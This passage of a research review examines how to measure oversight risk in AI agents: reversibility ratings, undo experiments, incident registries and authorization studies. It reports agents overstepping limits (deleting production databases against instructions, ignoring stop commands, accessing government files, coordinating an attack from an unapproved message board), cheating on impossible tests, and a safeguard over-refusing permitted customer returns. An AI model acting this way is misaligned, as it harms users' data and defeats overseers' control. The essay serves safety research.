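A tool's developers could in principle supply the ratings. MCP lets them label a tool as read-only or destructive, among other things. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes for 481 tools and found that 118 (24.5%) differed from the registry. Some differ because no combination of labels means "compensable". But for 20 tools, using the developers' labels would remove an approval prompt that the registry requires. Developers had marked ten of those 20 as read-only, while the registry places them in R4. Nobody has established which rating is correct in these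 cases.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that developers had supplied no label for 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in a random draw of MCP servers. Even complete labels would leave gaps. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) catalogs eight ways agents' calls can leave outside systems in a bad state, and finds that the standard MCP labels cannot fully express any of the safeguards that would prevent them.

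### Testing the undo

A more direct check is to carry out an action, try to undo it, and compare the results. Waghmare and Sufi did this with text files, Git, a small SQLite database and browser tabs. They chose cases to test particular claims, so the experiments show how an undo can fail but not how often it does.

In the file experiments, an agent edited a document and, in some cases, a colleague edited it afterward. Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original text, but it also erased the colleague's work in all eight cases where there was any. A stricter rule, which restored the copy only if nobody had edited the file after the agent, kept the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place. Merging the versions worked best. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs, but made no change when both had edited the same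 line.

The database result was more misleading. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the experimenters undid the agent's action by dropping the table, which also deleted the row. Because the database then matched its original state exactly, an automatic before-and-after comparison would have reported a perfect recovery.

Undoing a Git commit (a saved set of changes) can fail, even though Git is supposed to be the easy case and the registry rates a commit as R1. After an ordinary commit, the documented undo command restored everything the experimenters measured. When a merge of two branches was pending, it restored the files but lost the markers that recorded the merge. When a colleague had made a later commit, it removed that commit from the branch and left the agent's there.

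Some ratings were also too pessimistic. The registry places the tool for changing database rows in R4 because each change takes effect before the tool returns. The experimenters could still reverse a change using a saved copy of the old values. Their reversal did not affect later edits to other rows, and it did nothing if someone had since changed the same row.

Whether unsaved text could be recovered after closing a browser tab depended on the browser and the web page. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box when the experimenters reopened the tab, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor. The registry assigns closing a tab to one class, R3, but no single class fits all of these results.

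Several of these failures depended on events after the call. A rating made beforehand has to predict whether the action can still be undone when somebody notices the mistake, and by then colleagues may have edited files or backups may have expired. Entries in the registry can state a time limit for undoing an action, but the experiments did not test any. A more accurate rating for deleting a file might be "restorable for 30 days, unless someone else changes the folder".

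### When the harm lies in the sequence

Rating calls one at a time also misses harm that builds up over several. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step can limit which corrections remain possible later. An agent could also leak a private file by reading it and then including its contents in the address of a web page it requests, although neither call changes anything.

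Waghmare and Sufi's software has a guard that, once an agent has read data, treats any call that could send data out as R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, to see where the guard would have paused them. Someone had planted malicious instructions in 949 of the runs.

In 29 runs, a successful attack could be traced to a particular action. The guard would have asked for approval before that action in all 29. A simple read/write rule, which asks before any call that changes something, would have done so in 18. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard produced 1,904 approval points, only nine more than the read/write rule.

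All 11 extra cases came from the decision to treat web requests as possible leaks. When Waghmare and Sufi counted those requests as ordinary reading, coverage fell back to 18. The replay is therefore decent evidence for watching what agents send to the web but weak evidence for the five classes, since a read/write rule that also covered web requests might have done as well. Asking for approval also doesn't always prevent dangerous commands, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the ones they saw.

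### Looking for a way back before each call

POLAR, a system by Kang and colleagues, works out how to undo a tool call instead of looking up a class. An expert first describes each tool in a given business, and might record that another tool exactly reverses its effects, that they can be undone while some condition holds, or that a further action compensates for them at a certain loss. Two other labels mark tools that use up something irreplaceable or affect the outside world, for instance by sending an email.

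Before the agent changes anything, POLAR reads the current state of the database and searches backward for a sequence of calls that would undo the change. Each step in the sequence gets a score between 0 and 1:

exact reversal: score = w

compensation: score = w × (1 − loss)

irreplaceable or outside effect: score = 0

Here w is the expert's confidence in the description. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. Suppose the expert is 0.95 confident that an agent can rebook a canceled flight at a loss of 0.1. The score is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, so POLAR allows the call. At a loss of 0.2, the score would be 0.76, and POLAR would refuse it.

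Scoring a sequence by its weakest step ensures that one irreversible step blocks the whole sequence. It also ignores the number of steps. Ten steps that each score 0.9 get 0.9 together, but if those scores were independent chances of success, all ten would succeed only 35% of the time.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR improved average task scores in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The clearest gains were at the airline, where four of the six models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest models did worse. At the shop, five of the six did worse, by as much as 0.24. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because they affect the outside world, although customers are entitled to request them.

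POLAR's gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. In one airline test, Kang and colleagues let POLAR accept only exact reversals. No airline tool has an exact reversal, so this version refused nearly every change. It still raised the tested model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system, perhaps because a weak model's changes are so often wrong. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show a benefit beyond cautious refusal. They also note that task scores don't measure prevented harm, and nobody checked which of the 1,745 blocked decisions would have been harmful.

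POLAR never runs the reversal sequence it finds or fully simulates the state after the call, so the sequence is only a hypothesis about how to recover. It could fail for the same reasons as the documented Git command.

### Agents as repairers

A correct rating is only useful if someone can carry out the recovery. That may well be the agent, and its skill at a task is a poor predictor of its skill at recovering from trouble. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran agents through 12 office workflows, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. They ran each workflow once normally and once with a fault, under otherwise the same conditions.

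In the main experiment, the server completed a request but the connection dropped before the agent received confirmation. An agent that has just charged a customer $1,200 sees only a timeout, and if it tries again, it may charge the customer twice. Sah and colleagues counted a recovery as successful only if the agent finished the job without duplicating anything. They calculated the recovery rate only over runs for which the matching run without the fault had succeeded.

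Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs but recovered in 46.7% of the cases that counted. With the simplest method, retrying after any error, the Llama models recovered 42.8% of the time. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, together recovered 21.5% of the time with that method, although they completed about 79% of normal runs. Twelve workflows are too few for a precise comparison, but all four models completed normal runs much more often than they recovered from faults.

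Recovery depended heavily on when the fault struck. When it struck before the server had changed anything, the two newer models recovered 78.4% of the time just by retrying. On the four workflows where a fault could interrupt a change halfway, retrying alone never worked. Checking what had happened and then retrying worked on one of these four, but on the other three the agent could not see the half-finished state or had no suitable way to repair it.

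Recovery depended at least as much on the server as on the model. Sah and colleagues attached an identifying key to each request so that servers could ignore duplicates. When only some servers supported this, the newer models recovered 33.2% of the time. When every server did, repeating a request became harmless, and the same models recovered 97.2% of the time.

These faults came with an error message, but an agent that deletes the wrong table gets a message confirming success. *UndoBench* therefore provides little evidence of how well agents undo their own mistakes.

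People also can't count on agents to recognize in advance which actions call for care. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models to ask for confirmation before destructive calls. The models learned to ask when using the tools they had practiced on, but did so much less often with unfamiliar tools, because they had associated caution with the practiced tools' names. Adding labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. It is probably safer to give ratings to separate software that can block a call than to give them to the model as advice.

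Some developers build undo into the agent's routine. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs faults in cloud services. It records the current state, tries a repair of at most 20 commands, and then scores the service's health from its alerts, broken service agreements and failed machines. If the score has worsened, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. The system solved 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 when it kept trying without undoing its failed attempts and 2 when it had only one attempt.

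STRATUS assumes that its undo is exact and lets only one of its agents change the system at a time, which rules out the problem of colleagues' later edits. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context along with its environment and keeps a memory of what went wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool to request a rollback when it decides that its approach is failing. These systems recover well from failures that the agent or a health score can detect, but offer less protection against an agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing.

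### Cautious defaults and saved copies

Defenders of reversibility can reply that ratings don't have to be accurate if they err on the side of caution. Waghmare and Sufi's software, for example, treats any unknown call as irreversible. The owner can also often make an action reversible instead of predicting whether it will be. Chen and colleagues replace file deletion with a move to a backup volume, and reject any action they have no way to undo. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot before every destructive action, on the principle that nothing within the system's control is then truly irreversible. It still recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside that control.

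Waghmare and Sufi let a saved copy move an action into R1 only if the software confirms the copy before the call runs. When they made the copy unavailable in their file experiments, the action reverted to R4 and the edit did not go ahead.

This is a good reply for files and databases that the owner controls, because a tested copy removes most of the need to judge the action. Copies help much less elsewhere. In the replay, saved copies eliminated one of the 1,904 approval points in ordinary runs, because hardly any of those runs included a file edit that qualified. The recorded tasks were mostly customer service and office work, and an agent that writes code would presumably benefit more.

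If more than half of all tools have no label, a cautious default that treats each of them as irreversible will produce a great many prompts. That could bring back the approval fatigue that ratings were supposed to relieve.

A company might do better to ask two questions than to sort actions into five classes. The first is whether the effect stays inside systems the company controls, and the second is whether the company has a tested copy of the affected data. Raters seem able to agree on something close to the first question, and the company can check the second itself. A copy of the production database stored where Agent A's credential can't reach it would make a deletion recoverable, whether or not anyone had rated the call correctly. The company would have to notice the deletion before the copy expired, and restore the data without losing orders that customers had placed since the copy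 was made.

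## Which measure goes with failure in incidents and evaluations

A company can test its own backups and reviewers, but finding out which measure best predicts oversight failure in general is harder. Researchers would need to score thousands of deployed agents on all four measures, then compare the agents that later caused lasting harm with those that didn't. Nobody has published a study like that. The available evidence comes from incident registries, which omit nearly all the agents that caused no trouble, and from experiments with simulated users and accounts.

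### Harm and autonomy in the Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. It counts harm as "realized" only if a real party suffered a consequence, so a researcher's proof that an attack would work doesn't qualify. Its main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself.

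Each record is labeled by the most independent action the agent took during the event. An assistant acts within a request its user has just made. An approval-gated agent needs explicit confirmation for a consequential action. A semi-autonomous agent takes several such actions without approval, within a task a user delegated. A fully autonomous agent runs continuously without anyone approving its actions.

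Harm occurred in 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for approval-gated agents, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Because of how events get into the registry, these figures don't show that autonomy is dangerous. The table separates field events (attacks seen in real use and failures that happened without an attacker) from research findings (vulnerability reports and demonstrations).

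| Autonomy in the event | Records | Field events | Field events with harm | Research findings | Research findings with harm | Share of all records with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 6 | 76 | 1 | 8% |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 | 23 | 0 | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 | 117 | 0 | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 30 | 26 | 2 | 54% |

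Field events usually involve harm at every level of autonomy (78 of 94 overall), probably because harm brings them to public attention. Research findings almost never involve harm (3 of 242), because researchers usually publish them before anyone gets hurt. Most records for assistants are research findings, while more than half of those for fully autonomous agents are field events. The rise from 8% to 54% therefore mostly reflects how each event became public.

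Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full catalog as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of events. The adjusted shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. The approval-gated group has too few field events for a reliable adjustment, so this doesn't show that autonomy is harmless.

Even with a perfect adjustment, we couldn't compare harm per run, because nobody knows how often people used each type of agent. The registry's main analysis includes 32 records of harm for fully autonomous agents and 7 for assistants. If people had run the autonomous agents 32 million times and the assistants 7 million times, each type would have caused one recorded harm per million runs. If they had instead run the autonomous agents 320 million times, the assistants would have caused ten times as many recorded harms per run as the autonomous agents.

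Harmless runs can look like the ones that end badly. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off approval prompts in environments containing credentials that could reach production databases. Two of their agents deleted tables from live systems. Both tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, so nobody lost any data and the organization recorded no security incident. An incident registry would include these agents only if they had deleted something important.

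Kumar and colleagues base their autonomy labels on what the agent did in the event rather than how the product normally works. If a user turns off the prompts in a product that normally asks for approval, and the agent then deletes a database, the incident is labeled semi-autonomous or higher. The labels can't serve as predictions made in advance because they depend partly on what went wrong.

The registry also cannot be used to rank the four measures. None of its 487 records includes information on tool access, and the sources contain too little detail on reversibility for Kumar and colleagues to analyze it.

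### Failures to notice, stop and repair

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University studied what people could still do when an agent failed. They selected 695 incidents from two public repositories and sorted them into 12 failure modes, which can overlap. They rated autonomy as low if the user took part in each contribution the agent made, and high if the agent took the lead while the user only delegated, approved or observed. This rating would probably put Agents A and B in the same group, even though one raises 80 prompts a day and the other none.

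All 12 failure modes occurred at both low and high autonomy. Four roughly match steps of oversight, and the table shows how common each was among the 453 low-autonomy and 242 high-autonomy incidents.

| Failure mode | Low-autonomy incidents | High-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Failure goes undetected | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| No timely intervention | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
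| No effective repair | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

High-autonomy incidents account for 54 of the 60 cases in which people saw a problem but had no real chance to stop it, and 20 of the 42 in which they couldn't repair the damage. Wang and colleagues counted the failures people documented, which doesn't show how often failures happen. They therefore draw no inference from differences in the size of the counts, and warn against concluding that autonomy mainly makes agents harder to stop.

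Another reason for caution about the 54 cases is that the definitions alone would produce some of the difference. An incident counts as high-autonomy when the person is not involved in each of the agent's contributions, and someone who isn't involved has few chances to intervene. Many low-autonomy incidents also involve chatbots whose only output is text, which leaves little to interrupt.

We learn more from comparing individual cases than from the counts. At low autonomy, an undetected error might be an invented reference in a consultant's report. At high autonomy, the coding agent Lovable wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw. Repair also differs between low and high autonomy. One chatbot repeated a false accusation that its developer had already removed, whereas Google's Antigravity agent deleted a drive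 partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Wang and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make an action reversible afterward, because undoing it depends on what the action left intact.

### Who stopped the system, if anyone

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines whether anything stopped the system in 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Two AI models from different companies coded the incidents independently, and Perez settled disagreements using rules fixed in advance. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 incidents, and nothing stopped the system in 972 of those (80%).

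More autonomous systems were stopped more often. The share stopped was 18% for tools that only return an output, 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 32% for agents. The pattern remained after Perez controlled for the type of harm.

Most of these stops had little to do with a supervisor catching a mistake, so they are not evidence that people supervise agents well. Companies, infrastructure providers, regulators and courts made 209 of the 241 stops, and the other 32 were automatic cut-offs inside the system. For example, Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian counts as a stop. Of the 120 incidents involving agents, 81 involved physical harm, often from vehicles or robots, and regulators have long had powers over vehicles. Perez also describes the autonomy label as the least reliable part of the coding.

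The study is more useful on why nobody stopped the agents. In 35 of the incidents involving agents, a stop would have been possible, but people lacked the means or the authority to make it. What they lacked was technical in 30 of these incidents and legal or institutional in five. Only six of the 30 involved software agents, so the finding may not apply to agents that edit files and databases.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, examined 22 incidents in which agents went, or tried to go, beyond what their operators had approved. Almost all took place during training, testing or evaluation. According to the reports, the agent continued instead of stopping or asking for help in 13 incidents. Reports of another five don't mention stopping. In one of the remaining four, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but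 the command didn't work because of a configuration error. The agent then tried to give up seven more times. A record showing only that it kept going would be misleading because it would omit these attempts to stop.

A developer has little reason to publish an incident report about an agent that stops at a boundary, so these figures don't mean that most agents fail to stop.

Bouke separates an agent's behavior from its surroundings by splitting the chance of an out-of-scope effect into two parts:

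chance of an effect = chance that the agent attempts it × chance that the environment lets it succeed

The environment allowed an out-of-scope effect in 20 of the 22 incidents, and 19 involved an open connection to the outside. Incident reports seldom include attempts that the environment blocked, so we can't use them to measure how much these openings raised the risk.

Experiments provide the clearest evidence that an agent's action space affects whether a failure happens. In *The Missing Boundary*, one of the studies Bouke reviews, agents lost control in 55% of runs when their instructions had become degraded and an unsafe action was also available, compared with 0%, 0% and 9% in the other three combinations. Yu, Carroll and Bentley, whom Bouke also cites, found violations in 85% of runs with tools and none in a text-only version, though an agent without tools obviously can't misuse them.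 With one model, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but succeeded in only 41%, so the environment blocked about half the runs that would otherwise have caused a violation.

### Five incidents on four measures

The table scores five widely reported incidents. A "yes" means that the measure would count the agent as highly autonomous.

| Incident | Few interventions? | Long unattended run? | Broad access? | Hard to undo? |
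|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes: commands ran without individual approval | Unknown | Yes: a live production database | No: a snapshot reportedly allowed recovery |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Unknown: Kiro asks for authorization by default | Unknown | Yes: an engineer's elevated permissions | Partly: service returned, reportedly after about 13 hours |
| OpenClaw inbox | No: the user repeatedly told it to stop | Unknown | Yes: a working Gmail inbox | Yes: over 200 emails reportedly lost for good |
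| PocketOS | Unknown | Unknown: the deletion took about nine seconds | Yes: a production database and its backups | Yes at the time: later recovery unknown |
| Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown: OpenAI noticed 54 days later | Yes: the open internet and a government system | Yes: nobody can take back files already read |

Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during a code freeze, although the founder had repeatedly told it not to change anything. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's admission that it had acted "without permission". This appears to be the incident that Ghanem cites, in which a snapshot made recovery possible. Measured by its final effect, the deletion was reversible, even though it became one of the best-known examples of an agent destroying data.

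Amazon disputes the usual account of the Kiro incident. The Financial Times reported that the agent decided to delete and recreate a system, causing a 13-hour outage. Wang and colleagues add that Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for production changes. Amazon publicly blamed a misconfigured role and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region and prompted no customer inquiries. The Decoder reports that Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

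The two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI, but both cite excessive permissions. A review of Kiro's action space could have found the problem before the outage. A count of human interventions might have missed it, because Kiro asks for authorization by default, according to the spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. Neither side's account establishes whether anyone approved the deletion.

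The OpenClaw incident is the hardest one to capture with intervention counts. A director of alignment at Meta watched the agent start deleting her email and sent several stop commands from her phone. It continued until she reached her computer and ended the process directly. She noticed the problem and decided to intervene almost immediately, so the first two steps of oversight worked. A log of the session would show frequent intervention by an attentive expert, but oversight failed because the commands had no effect.

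At PocketOS, an agent in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine task on a test system when it used a token that the company had issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed it to delete production data, and within about nine seconds the agent had deleted the database and its backups. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) attributes the loss of the backups to credentials that reached both the live database and the backup store. It is unclear whether anyone later recovered the data. No reviewer could have responded in nine seconds, so the company could have prevented the loss only earlier, when it issued the token and decided where to keep its backups.

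The Medicare case involved disclosure rather than deletion. An OpenAI agent working on a health research task accessed public and non-public files on Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quoted the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the agent might also have compromised three other government systems. Bouke cites a report in The Record about growing doubts over whether the agent had "hacked" the portal.

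According to Bouke, the access took place on June 18, OpenAI detected it on August 11, and the public learned of it on September 24. If the agent had altered the files instead of reading them, a backup kept for 30 days would have expired before anyone knew it was needed.

Broad access is the only factor present in all five cases, but this doesn't show that it predicts failure best. The choice of cases guarantees much of the result, because an agent that wipes a sealed test container doesn't make the news. The two agents that deleted temporary tables also had broad access. The cases do show that each of the other measures can miss a serious failure. The OpenClaw user intervened repeatedly, the PocketOS deletion took seconds, and the damage at Replit was reversible.

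### When agents exceed their authority

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can count the runs in which nothing went wrong. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within what their users have asked for. They expanded 44 documented cases of agents overstepping into 286 tasks. For instance, a user asks for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete, and the agent starts deleting them.

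In each task, the agent can finish in a permitted way but is also technically able to take a specific forbidden action. The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. Every task included some pressure to overstep, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut, so these rates aren't estimates for everyday use.

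The table compares the rate of overstepping across several possible predictors. The comparisons for harm and pressure use matched pairs of tasks.

| Possible predictor | Comparison | Runs that overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the user before finishing | Asked / did not ask | 14.0% / 21.6% |
| Source of the pressure | Malicious instructions / ordinary pressure | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| Direct harm from the forbidden action | Harmful / not directly harmful | 17.9% / 20.8% |
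| Reasoning effort | High / low | 19.1% / 19.3% |
| Completing the task | Completed / not completed | 19.1% / 19.7% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant overall. Asking the user is the predictor closest to a measure of human intervention. After the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were 40% lower in runs where the agent asked. More human involvement went with fewer failures, as people who favor intervention counts would expect.

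In 313 runs, an agent both asked a question and overstepped. In 214 of these, every question came after the first forbidden action, too late to prevent it. The agent asked something beforehand in only 99. Counting questions per run would not distinguish an agent that asks permission from one that acts first and checks later.

The simulated user also makes asking look more effective than it might be in practice. It always refused the forbidden action when the agent proposed it, whereas the people in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Zhang and colleagues say they would need studies with real users before treating the association as a benefit of asking.

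Differences between models suggest that asking is only part of the explanation. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in about 8% of runs and GLM 5.3 in about 30%, yet GLM overstepped more often (23.7% against 19.6%). The researchers also ran 30 tasks three times each with every agent. If each run had an independent 19% chance of overstepping, about 47% of the pairings of agent and task would have included at least one overstep. The actual figure was 24%, which means that the same agents tended to overstep on the same tasks, so the particular situation evidently matters a great deal.

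The study doesn't test the other three measures. Every agent could take the forbidden action, so the action space didn't vary in the relevant way. Runs lasted about five minutes, too short to reveal problems that develop over hours. The researchers recorded whether an action was harmful but didn't separately record whether anyone could undo it.

Other experiments suggest that agents often fail to ask because they don't recognize the danger. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated real incidents and changed one element at a time. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard, such as a list of files with no content. The agent's own text did not identify the hazard before it acted in any of the 164 sessions. When the user's message repeated the rule, 67% to 80% of sessions were still harmful, compared with 83% to 98% after a neutral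 note of the same length.

Giving an agent a way to ask a person can still help when it can't complete a task honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, another study Bouke reviews, agents had to pass tests that contradicted their instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. Letting GPT-5 flag a task for a person reduced cheating from 54% to 9%.

### Long runs and difficult tasks

Bouke's model gives one reason to expect more failures in longer runs. Each attempt may finish the task, lead the agent to stop safely, or produce an out-of-scope effect. If the chances stay constant, the probability of an out-of-scope effect within K attempts is:

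F(K) = (e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Here e is the chance of such an effect on each attempt, and h is the chance that the run ends for any of the three reasons. Suppose e is 0.001 and an agent has up to 400 attempts. If it can neither finish nor stop, h is also 0.001 and the probability of such an effect during the run is 33%. If it also has a 1% chance per attempt of finishing or stopping, the probability is 9%, and allowing more attempts hardly raises it. Long runs are therefore most dangerous when an agent is stuck and keeps trying.

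A large incident in 2026 fits this pattern. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents set up an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of those discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The figure compares tasks rather than attempts, and doesn't show that discussing a task led to an attack.

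Run length alone is a weaker guide. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes two coding runs that both reached a limit of 80 rounds, long after the agent had evidence that it was blocked. In one, the agent asked to guess credentials at round 69, while in the other it made no unsafe request. In a third run, the agent asked for help and stopped at round 43. These are selected examples, but they show that an agent can persist without behaving unsafely.

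Agents also broke rules more often in harder settings in *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of medical patients. Among runs that achieved everything the patient needed, 11% broke a rule in the easiest settings, 24% in the standard ones and 45% in the hardest. The most common problem was acting without a necessary permission.

In Anthropic's usage data, humans are less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. If agents also break more rules on hard tasks, low intervention and failure will occur together even if neither causes the other. A fair test of whether intervention rate predicts failure would have to compare tasks of similar difficulty, which incident registries don't allow.

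### Predicting a failure and predicting how bad it is

A measure can predict whether something will go wrong without predicting how bad it will be. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this distinction in a formula:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Researchers who grade agents' actions usually treat reversibility as one part of severity, along with factors such as blast radius, which is how widely the harm spreads. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) scores an action on whether the environment offers a way to restore the earlier state, whether the effect reaches other people, and whether it gives someone new access. *AURA-Eval* (2026) considers reversibility alongside the intensity and scale of the harm, and assesses whether the real-world consequences can be undone as well as whether the data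 can be restored. Waghmare and Sufi say that their reversibility classes don't replace judgments about severity or authorization.

| Measure | What it adds about whether a failure happens | What it adds about how bad it is |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Agents that consult the user overstep less often, but a total count includes routine approvals and questions asked too late | Very little |
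| Unattended run time | Longer runs give a stuck agent more chances to overstep and delay discovery, but no study here isolates the effect | Something, where damage grows or backups expire before anyone notices |
| Action space | Experiments show that removing or blocking an action prevents the failures that depend on it | Sets an upper limit on the damage |
| Reversibility | Nothing about whether the agent makes a mistake, but it determines whether people can still repair one | The most about how much of the damage will last |

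In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents that asked the user overstepped about a third less often, and the worst combination of model and harness overstepped about 2.5 times as often as the best. Severity can vary far more than these rates. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance per month of deleting a database, and losing it for good would cost $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 a month. If asking the user prevented a third of the deletions, the expected loss would fall to about $6,700. If a tested backup that the agent can't reach reduced the cost of each deletion to $1,000, it would fall to $10. These costs are invented, but differences this large are plausible when one company has a working backup and another has none.

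The Medicare portal is a different case because no backup could have undone the disclosure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that when harm is irreversible, neither review nor the ability to undo actions can replace prevention. In practice, prevention means limiting what an agent can do, for example by closing its outside connections or taking away a credential. It is also the most reliable option when harm happens quickly, as in the deletion that took nine seconds.

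Nobody has compared all four measures on the same runs. Of the 102 agent evaluations Bouke reviewed, only 23 distinguish even partly between an action the environment blocked and one that succeeded, and 79 don't separate running out of time or attempts from failing. A company with its own agents could collect better data by recording the agent's permissions, the available backups and the planned supervision before each run, and the outcome afterward, even when nothing went wrong.
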